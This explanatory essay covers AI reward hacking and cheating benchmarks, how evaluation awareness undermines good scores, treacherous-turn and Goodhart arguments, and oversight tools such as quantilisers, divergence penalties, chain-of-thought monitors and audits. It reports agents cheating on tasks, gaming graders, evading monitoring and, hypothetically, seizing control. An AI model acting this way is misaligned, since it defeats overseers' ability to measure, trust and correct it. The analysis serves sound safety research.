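CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents try to cheat in ten categories of work. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, and nearly all contain a clue about how to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata mentions a file that contains the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't.

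In another task, an agent running Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven failed checks, it found a colleague's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in its next action.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents, whose overall scores ranged from 11% to 78%. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs a tracker that also includes reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results, and three models appear in both sets of published figures.

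| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models on both measures, but which of the other two cheats more depends on the measure. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios but doesn't describe them, so we can't attribute the differences to particular tasks. But CheatBench's results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of attempts at mathematical research, and scored zero in five other categories. CheatBench gives all ten categories equal weight. The model's overall score would be 34% if mathematics counted for half the total, and zero if the test covered only software engineering.

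The wording of the task also affects how often models cheat. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked models to show their chess ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best current chess algorithms. The original wording could easily suggest that using a chess program was allowed. Adding "Don't cheat!" to a prompt can also reduce cheating substantially, but a reminder to work independently raised the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that such instructions sometimes work well because developers have trained models to follow instructions so closely.

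Most of CheatBench's tasks leave the rules to common sense because, in ordinary work, nobody lists every form of dishonesty in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead uses cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The explicit rules may be one reason this is lower than most of CheatBench's figures, but the models and tasks also differed.

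Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks where the possible shortcuts include skipping a verification step and tampering with the evaluation. Skipping a check is much less serious than altering one, so a single shortcut rate could combine carelessness with sabotage.

The reported rate of cheating depends on the unit of counting, even when everyone agrees on what cheating is. CheatBench usually reports the share of attempts that contain cheating, but in software engineering it counts a task as cheated if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. If an agent cheats in 10% of attempts and makes five independent attempts at each task, it will cheat at least once on about 41% of tasks.

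### One model, three measurements of ability

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures capability by a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it treats the attempts that involved cheating.

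| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

A model's measured time horizon depends on how we count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and its time horizon is less than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the horizon is well over 20 hours. If we discard the cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%, and the horizon is slightly over 20 hours.

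None of these methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved, while counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting the test. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

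METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test results that OpenAI supplied.

### Two readings of a low cheating rate

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. It may cheat less than other models, for example because OpenAI has trained it to respect the user's intentions. Or it may be better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

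OpenAI's system card, the model's safety report, gives some support to the second reading. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. These findings don't show that the model used either ability in Gray Swan's scenarios.

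Models can adapt their answers to a test. Højmark and colleagues show one model reasoning that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. In another case, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. Both models would have looked loyal to users. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

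But recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. On CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often than the others. Earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. If newer models were generally hiding their cheating from tests, we would expect the opposite trend. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

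METR applies similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade detection. Visible cheating could drop because training removed the tendency to cheat or because it taught the model to avoid getting caught, and you can't tell which happened from the rate alone.

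## What can good scores tell an overseer?

A good score is evidence about a system's strategy only if a system with a different strategy would probably have scored worse. So even a long, accurate record of good scores may give no reason to expect that the system will keep serving the goal.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on such a record goes as follows.

| Step | Logical or empirical? |
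|---|---|
| 1. An overseer trusts a score because it has agreed with the goal in the past. | Empirical |
| 2. It agreed because serving the goal was then the best way to score. | Empirical |
| 3. More ability, a bigger reward or new access can make gaming score better. | Empirical |
| 4. A system that always uses the best-scoring strategy then switches to gaming. | Logical |
| 5. The system's score does not fall when it switches. | Logical |
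| 6. An overseer who sees only the scores gets no clear warning. | Logical, if the other steps hold |

If a system knows how each strategy will score, its score can't fall when it switches, because it could have kept its old strategy, as in the two-strategy model. Without that knowledge, the score can stall or fall when the system tries something new. The small models that rewrote their own tests earned little from it at first, and OpenAI's agents earned nothing by attacking Hugging Face. If the score instead rises faster, an overseer can mistake that for progress.

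The argument's empirical steps may be false in a particular case. The scorer may check everything that matters, so that gaming it never scores better than pursuing the goal. Or gaming may have scored better from the start, in which case anyone who compared the scores with the goal would have found the mismatch. It also doesn't follow from the argument that a switch is likely, because a system that would never game the scorer could have exactly the same record.

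### How much a run of passes is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is purely reward-seeking, which here means that it works only for its score, and a 90% chance that it serves the goal. The odds that it is reward-seeking are then 1 to 9. After each result, the overseer can update these odds with *Bayes' rule* by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system is reward-seeking divided by its probability if the system serves the goal.

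On tasks where the score and the goal agree, both kinds of system behave the same way. A good score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many good scores the overseer sees.

The overseer learns more from tasks where the score and the goal conflict, provided there is a separate way to check the goal. A system passes such a test if it serves the goal and gives up the extra points. Suppose a system that serves the goal always passes, while a reward-seeking one passes half the time. Each pass then halves the odds that the system is reward-seeking. If those odds start at 1 to 9, five passes reduce them to 1 to 288, a probability of about 0.3%.

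But a reward-seeking system may recognise these tests and behave well in them. If such a system passes 95% of them, five passes only reduce the probability that the system being tested is reward-seeking from 10% to about 8%. Getting that probability below 1% takes 47 passes, compared with four if a reward-seeking system passes only half the time.

Even this assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch a reward-seeking system. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that such a system has learned to recognise the whole set of tests and passes them all, and a 50% chance that it recognises none and has a 50% chance of passing each one. Five passes then leave the probability that the system is reward-seeking at 5.4%, and further passes cannot bring it below about 5.3%, so the overseer needs a different kind of test to lower it further.

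A failure can be much more informative than a pass. If an overseer starts with a 10% probability that a system is reward-seeking, and reward-seeking systems fail half the tests while systems that serve the goal fail 2% by mistake, one failure raises that probability to 74%. If reward-seeking systems recognise the tests and fail only 5% of them, one failure raises it to 22%.

High scores can even give an overseer reason to suspect that a system is reward-seeking. Suppose that both kinds of system can solve 60% of a set of hard problems, and that a reward-seeking one also fakes solutions to three-quarters of the rest, for a success rate of 90%. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is reward-seeking, five successes in a row should raise that estimate to 46%.

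The 10% starting point is a judgement, and good scores on ordinary tasks can't settle a disagreement about it. A sceptic who starts at 50% and an optimist who starts at 1% will still be at 50% and 1% after a thousand good scores. Five passes on the unrecognised tests would lower their estimates to about 3% and 0.03%.

### When a system can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the point about ordinary tasks. If two hypotheses about a system predict identical behaviour in every available test, no analysis of the test results can distinguish them. The proof is short because it assumes that two such hypotheses exist. Whether training produces systems that fit the worse one is an empirical question. To show that such a system is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled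 a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

More encouragingly, the paper also proves that the less a system can learn about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Suppose its only clue is a signal that is right 60% of the time in both settings, and it must fail no more than 5% of tests. Its best strategy is to game only some of the times the signal indicates ordinary use, which lets it game in at most 7.5% of ordinary tasks. That maximum rises to 45% if the signal is right 90% of the time, and to 95% if it is right 95% of the time. Tests can therefore be useful without being perfectly realistic, but they quickly become less useful as systems get better at recognising them.

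Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts from both and asked 12 models which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may not resemble the traffic a company sees.

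Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the question directly, but this assumes that the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models and found that it distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these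 abilities the benchmark measured. To pass 95% of conflict tests, a reward-seeking model would need both abilities. Nobody knows how common such models are, but one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Arguments about more capable AI

Writers on AI risk have used similar reasoning to argue that good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones. The best-known version is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines that driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and that people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as they make it more capable, so they release it. Once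 it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own aims, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

The accidents in this story came from poor judgement, which greater ability corrects. A falling accident rate is therefore evidence of better judgement, but it doesn't show what an AI with excellent judgement will use it for.

A treacherous turn may involve deception from the start, if the AI behaves well only because it is weak. But Bostrom also describes a version that needs no deception before the switch. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This is the two-strategy model with much higher stakes. An overseer who searched for a hidden plan before the switch would find none,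 though they might still find the flaw in the goal.

Scott Garrabrant's blog post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* explains the treacherous turn as an effect of selection. The first level is the overstatement described earlier. At the second level, the correlation between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme proxy values. Suppose the proxy is a random whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the goal equals the proxy unless the proxy is 1,000, in which case the goal is 0. The correlation is about 0.99, but choosing the highest proxy value gives the lowest possible goal value.

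On the third level, another agent causes this deliberately. People want an AI that will always do what they want, but they can only choose one that does so in training, while it has little power. An AI with other aims can get itself chosen by behaving well in training, and it needs to stop doing what people want only after it has gained power. Garrabrant later replaced the post with the four-variant scheme described earlier, which keeps this explanation under the adversarial variant.

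Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for a danger that can arise without an opponent. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a system searching for the highest value of a proxy will tend to find places where the proxy overstates the goal. Suppose a system must choose between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The estimates are all right on average, but the system will choose a losing action about 90% of the time, because it will probably overestimate at least one of them by enough to rank it first. More capable systems search more options, so they have more chances to find such errors.

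Arbital concedes that nobody had worked out convincingly when the curse applies. The theorems about heavy-tailed errors have since supplied part of the answer.

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual failure and a sudden one. In the gradual one, AI makes society much better at raising whatever can be measured, such as reported life satisfaction, and people slowly lose control, perhaps without any moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the sudden one, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, and these score well because good performance brings them more of it. They stop cooperating when a war, cyberattack or natural disaster leaves society unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once.

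In the sudden version, unlike in the two-strategy model, the state of the world triggers the switch, so measuring the systems' abilities would not show when this would happen. Many systems could also switch at once, in which case their average behaviour would give no more warning than one system's.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a much narrower target. But training modifies successful systems step by step, so it might produce one with roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He considers influence-seeking "very plausible" by default. The number of possible goals only weakly supports this, because we can't tell from it which goals training is likely to reach.

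### Can better proxies keep up?

These arguments mostly assume that a system's ability grows while its proxy stays the same, but developers can improve the proxy too. Many things people value are also linked, as sleep and exam results are, so it is hard to raise several of them a great deal without raising others. At any given level of ability, a system may therefore be unable to exploit small errors in its proxy. The tolerable error shrinks as ability grows, but more capable AI may also be better at learning what people want. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors shrink as fast as the tolerable error does, which the theorems don't determine.

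Failure may not be certain, but a proxy can improve every year and still end up with more error than is tolerable. Suppose its error starts at 8 units and falls by 20% a year, while the tolerable error starts at 10 and falls by 30%. After one year the error is 6.4, which is below the limit of 7. After two years it is 5.12, which is above the new limit of 4.9. An overseer would have to measure both quantities to see this coming, and Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

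Arbital's reply to the objection is that learning helps only if the AI is learning the right thing. Suppose its developers define human values as whatever human brains most want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as useful information and stops when they tell it to. Later it scans a brain and works out that feeding people heroin fits the definition best. It has nothing more to learn from their objections, so it ignores them. The AI switches because it has learned more, and it never deceives anybody. This is a better reply than arguing that the optimists have the burden of proof because there are more ways for the race to go badly than well. That argument has the same weakness as counting possible goals.

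Learning what people want also isn't enough if a system then pursues something else. The o3 checkpoint described earlier understood that its user wanted an odd number but gave the grader an even one.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* is more hopeful about failures in which no agent exploits the proxy. It describes the regressional and extremal variants as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That may be right where developers know roughly when to stop optimising, but it is less reassuring about the treacherous turn, which is an adversarial failure.

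### Will failures show early and small?

Another objection is that AI systems won't go straight from harmless behaviour to catastrophe. Weaker systems will try to game their scorers clumsily, people will notice, and developers will learn to fix the problem while the stakes are low. Reward hacking has so far mostly fitted this description. Models have tampered with tests in plain view, and researchers can provoke the behaviour and measure whether a remedy works.

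*What failure looks like* replies that fixing small failures can remove the warnings that would have prompted a larger response. If developers quickly correct every minor incident, there may never be a medium-sized one that persuades governments or companies to accept expensive precautions. Bostrom adds that an AI might malfunction on purpose, in a way that reassures the engineers who investigate. They would then trust the next system more, and it might share the first one's aims.

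The objection is strongest for gaming that helps a system even in small amounts, such as faking the answer to one programming problem. It is weaker for a strategy that is useful only if it succeeds completely. A system that could plan well enough to seize control would have little reason to make a weak attempt first, although a less competent system might misjudge its chances and reveal its intentions.

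### What would a fair test of the argument need?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what kind of model could test the most extreme version of these claims, that pursuing almost any specified goal far enough would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether this claim is true. They examine the argument that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a flawed goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, that people depend on those surroundings, and that a powerful enough AI can get round any restrictions.

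To be informative about this argument, a model must meet several conditions:

- It can't take things like "happiness" or "harm" as basic ingredients. A model in which the AI chooses between a button marked "help" and one marked "harm" assumes away the difficulty of defining them.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might act through other agents, copy itself, interfere with the restrictions physically, or use something its designers didn't know about.
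- The modellers must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the world.

The two-strategy model doesn't meet most of these conditions. It gives the AI two options, labelled honest and gaming, and includes nothing to dismantle and nobody to harm. It can show how a score could keep rising while an AI switches strategy, but not that a real AI would find a catastrophic strategy or be able to carry it out.

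Kovarik and colleagues worry that a model that met every condition would be too complicated to prove much about, and that the alternative, experimenting with ever more powerful AI, might be dangerous. They suggest that current science might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real. But they allow that researchers might break the problem into smaller parts and study each separately. Researchers can already study two of these parts, whether models recognise tests and whether training amplifies gaming. A sceptic can accept the results of such experiments and still doubt the larger conclusion, which also concerns levels of optimisation that may be impossible in practice.

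### A monitor used in training is a second proxy

An overseer who doesn't trust the score can add a monitor, such as a second AI that reads the system's work and flags signs of gaming. The monitor's verdicts provide separate evidence about the system's strategy as long as nobody trains the system on them. If the overseer reduces the system's reward whenever the monitor flags something, the monitor becomes another proxy, because training rewards the system equally for gaming less and for gaming in ways that the monitor misses.

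Suppose 10% of candidate models game their scorer, and a monitor catches 90% of those and never flags an honest model. If the developers discard the models it catches, only about 1.1% of the rest are gaming. Suppose instead that they train every candidate until the monitor stops flagging it, and that half of the gaming models stop gaming the scorer while the other half learn to evade the monitor. Every model then passes, but 5% of them are still gaming.

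The training has helped, because the share has fallen from 10% to 5%, but it has also made a pass meaningless. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes the same trade-off: if developers can always produce models that satisfy a test, the test is worthless as a test, but the models may be more likely to be aligned. In the example, training would be better than discarding only if it reformed about nine in ten of the gaming models. Discarding has a similar problem, because developers who keep making new candidates until one passes are also selecting for models that the monitor misses.

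Baker and colleagues (2025) study this problem for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The risk is smaller when a monitor is very hard to fool, as in the number puzzles.

This applies to human monitors too. *What failure looks like* says that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Developers often hope to correct a flawed proxy by training the system on people's feedback about its behaviour. As Kovarik and colleagues note, a system continually trained this way can be understood as maximising human approval over the long term, and people can approve of things they would reject if they understood them better.

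## Which forms of oversight survive a switch?

An overseer who wants to prevent or notice a strategy shift must do more than watch the score. They can limit how far a system moves from behaviour they trust, keep some measures out of its reward, check its work, read its internal activity, judge its individual steps, or remove its access to the scorer.

### Choosing less than the best

Early stopping limits optimisation by ending training before performance on the true goal can start to fall. Another way to limit optimisation is to avoid picking the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a design of this kind by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It warns that a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its instructions don't mention crashes.

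Taylor's *quantiliser* starts from a source of actions that people trust, such as a record of what human traders do. It ranks these actions by their proxy scores and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source. If human traders commit fraud in 1 action out of 100,000, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% will do so in at most 1 action out of 1,000. If it picks from the top 0.001%, every action could be a fraud. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes any answer at most n times as likely.

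A moderate q can work well. In the earlier case where 1 candidate in 1,000 had a large error, a random choice from the top 1% has an average true value of 2.43, close to the highest average for any cut-off. For a random choice from the top 0.1%, the average is almost zero.

The limit applies to how often the system games the proxy, so it gives little protection if a single act could be disastrous. It also applies to each choice separately, so a system that picks from the better half of its options at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it would be under the trusted source. A quantiliser will also hardly ever use a strategy that its trusted source hardly ever uses, even if the strategy is honest and much better.

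### Penalising actions or where they lead

A KL penalty also limits optimisation. The usual penalty compares how likely the trained and reference policies are to take each action in a given situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that this is the wrong comparison, because small differences in action can lead to very different situations.

One example is the diabetes simulation, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin each time looks close to the trusted policy, but it leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

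Suppose a policy chooses every hour between a low dose, after which glucose rises by one unit, and a high dose, after which it falls by one. The trusted policy chooses each half the time, and a cheaper policy chooses the low dose 60% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only about 0.02 an hour, but after 100 hours glucose has risen by at least 20 units in 54% of patients on the cheaper policy, compared with 3% on the trusted one.

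Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, which would detect the drift in glucose. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

They also replace KL divergence with *chi-squared (χ²) divergence*. This is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the trusted one does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If the trusted policy games the proxy once in 100,000 attempts and the new one does so half the time, the KL divergence is about 5 and the χ² divergence is about 25,000. The difference matters most for very rare behaviour. In the earlier example, a policy that gave one-in-a-trillion answers 0.1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.02, but its χ² divergence is about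 a million.

This penalty has a theorem behind it. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the trusted policy's behaviour, and measure each improvement over that policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1.5 with a χ² divergence of 4 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy improvement to 2 and the divergence to 16, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the true reward could fall by as much as 0.5. The theorem holds whatever strategy produced the higher score, so it still applies after a switch. But the overseer needs to know r, which means measuring the true reward of at least some of the trusted policy's behaviour.

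Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several environments, including three that Pan and colleagues had used. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| Trusted policy, with no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
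| Trained on the proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the first row. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the χ² penalty also achieved about 85% of the improvement over the trusted policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only 11%. For chatbots, a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward. The trusted chatbot scored 16.37, the one with a KL penalty 16.81, and the one with a χ² penalty 16.94. The difference between the last two is smaller than the spread between runs of the KL version.

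These results are for the best strength of each penalty, and finding that strength required the true reward. An overseer who can't see the true reward would have to use the strength given by the theorem, which again depends on r. But the new penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess does less harm. It is harder to apply, though, because nobody can calculate the divergence exactly and a second neural network has to estimate it during training.

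A penalty of this kind doesn't help if the trusted policy already games the proxy often. It also discourages unfamiliar honest strategies as much as unfamiliar dishonest ones, so developers who want a system to discover something new have a reason to weaken the penalty.

### Measures that stay out of the reward

A held-out measure can reveal a switch because a system that fakes results for its scorer gains nothing by faking them on a measure that doesn't affect its score. The measure loses this advantage once somebody rewards good results on it, as happened with the funding rate at Wells Fargo.

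For AI systems, outside tests can provide such a measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, whose tracker includes reward hacking, pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. Its figures would still become less informative if developers trained their models on its 25 scenarios or used the scores to choose between candidate models.

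Overseers can also use several measures but hide which ones will count. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't tell what the exam would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives a modern example in which each measure's weight was public. US law schools knew the formula behind an influential ranking, so they admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

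In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker does two tasks, the employer wants a balance between them, and only the worker knows which is easier. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours to divide between reading and maths, and privately finds reading slightly easier to teach. If both subjects pay £20 an hour, she teaches only reading. Now suppose the school will toss a coin afterwards to decide which subject pays £30 an hour and which pays £10. Teaching only reading would earn her either £1,200 or £400, an average of £800, while dividing her time equally would earn her £800 for certain. A teacher who dislikes risk enough will therefore divide her time.

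The disadvantage is that workers who dislike risk want higher pay for accepting it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better for the employer than the secret one in any of these cases:

- The worker has no private information about which task is easier.
- The worker doesn't dislike risk enough for the uncertainty to produce effort on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't benefit much from a balance between the tasks.

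They also prove that the secret scheme can beat every open one in their model, for instance when the worker only slightly prefers one task. The open schemes in this comparison pay a fixed rate for each measure or let the worker choose from a menu of such rates. More complicated open schemes might do better but would be hard to design and explain.

This result doesn't carry over easily to reinforcement learning, which usually maximises average reward and so ignores risk. For such a system, tossing a coin to choose between two measures is the same as always rewarding their average. The coin toss can still help by making the system fake two things instead of one, as the homework mark did for the student, but an open rule that rewarded both would do the same.

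Keeping a test secret works more directly when gaming it depends on recognising it. Volkswagen's software had to detect the laboratory test, so unannounced measurements on the road would have been much harder to cheat. But secrecy also gives a capable system a reason to investigate the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

### Reasoning that graders don't see

A model's chain of thought can serve as a held-out measure of its strategy if training never rewards its content. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that read an agent's reasoning during training. The agent had found two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments. After staff noticed each hack and fixed the bugs that allowed it, the hacking rate collapsed. A second monitor, which saw only the agent's actions, caught almost nothing that the first one missed.

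OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model.

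Keeping the reasoning away from graders is difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood reviewed OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

The reasoning can become less informative anyway. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones and says it takes the decline "very seriously". In the same report, OpenAI describes the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

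### How many samples does an audit need?

An audit checks a sample of a system's work against the goal. If the system games 1 attempt in 1,000, an overseer needs to check about 3,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, because the chance that none of them involves gaming is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed is 3 divided by the rate, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 samples. If the auditors recognise only half the gaming they look at, they need twice as many.

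False alarms also become a problem when gaming is rare. If 1 attempt in 100,000 involves gaming, a sample of 300,000 contains about three real cases. If the auditors wrongly flag 1 honest attempt in 1,000, they must find those three among about 300 false alarms.

Larger samples give earlier warning, but with diminishing returns. In the earlier example of amplification, gaming rose from 0.001% to 50% of attempts in 115 training steps. A check of 300 attempts has a 95% chance of finding it by step 69, when its rate is 1%. A check of 3,000 is equally likely to find it by step 46, and a check of 30,000 by step 23. Each tenfold increase in sample size gives only 23 more steps of warning. An onset forecast could help the overseer decide when to increase the checks. But if a planner has so far worked honestly, no amount of sampling can reveal its first forgery in advance.

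### When does an audit deter gaming?

A system that expects audits may decide that gaming isn't worth the risk. Suppose gaming gains 10 points, and getting caught means losing those points and 40 more. If the chance of getting caught is d, the average gain from gaming is

10(1 − d) − 40d = 10 − 50d,

which is negative only when d is above 20%. If audits always detect gaming, the overseer has to audit more than 20% of attempts. If they detect it half the time, the overseer has to audit more than 40%. If they detect it less than a fifth of the time, gaming pays even when the overseer audits everything.

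Jacob and Levitt's method for finding cheating teachers caught only 4% of the lightest cheating they simulated. If such cheating gained a teacher 10 points and every class was audited, the penalty on top of losing those points would have to exceed 240 points to deter it.

During training, an audit lowers the average reward for gaming. In the two-strategy model, a system with an ability of 5.1 scores 71 by gaming and 70.4 by honest work. If the auditors catch 1% of the gaming and give it a score of zero, the average for gaming falls to 70.3, and honest work scores higher again. The share they have to catch grows with ability, to 7.5% at an ability of 6 and 25% at an ability of 10.

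An overseer who always catches 10% of the gaming therefore only postpones the switch, from an ability of 5 to 6.4. By then honest work is worth 75.6, so true value falls by 70.6 points instead of 65. This calculation also assumes that the system can't learn which kinds of gaming the auditors miss. If it can, the audit becomes a second proxy, like any monitor that developers use in training.

### Auditing the training itself

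Auditors can examine what training rewarded as well as how the finished model behaves. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to support about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests find no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about training is especially useful for judging a possible switch, because auditors can check records of what was rewarded even if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

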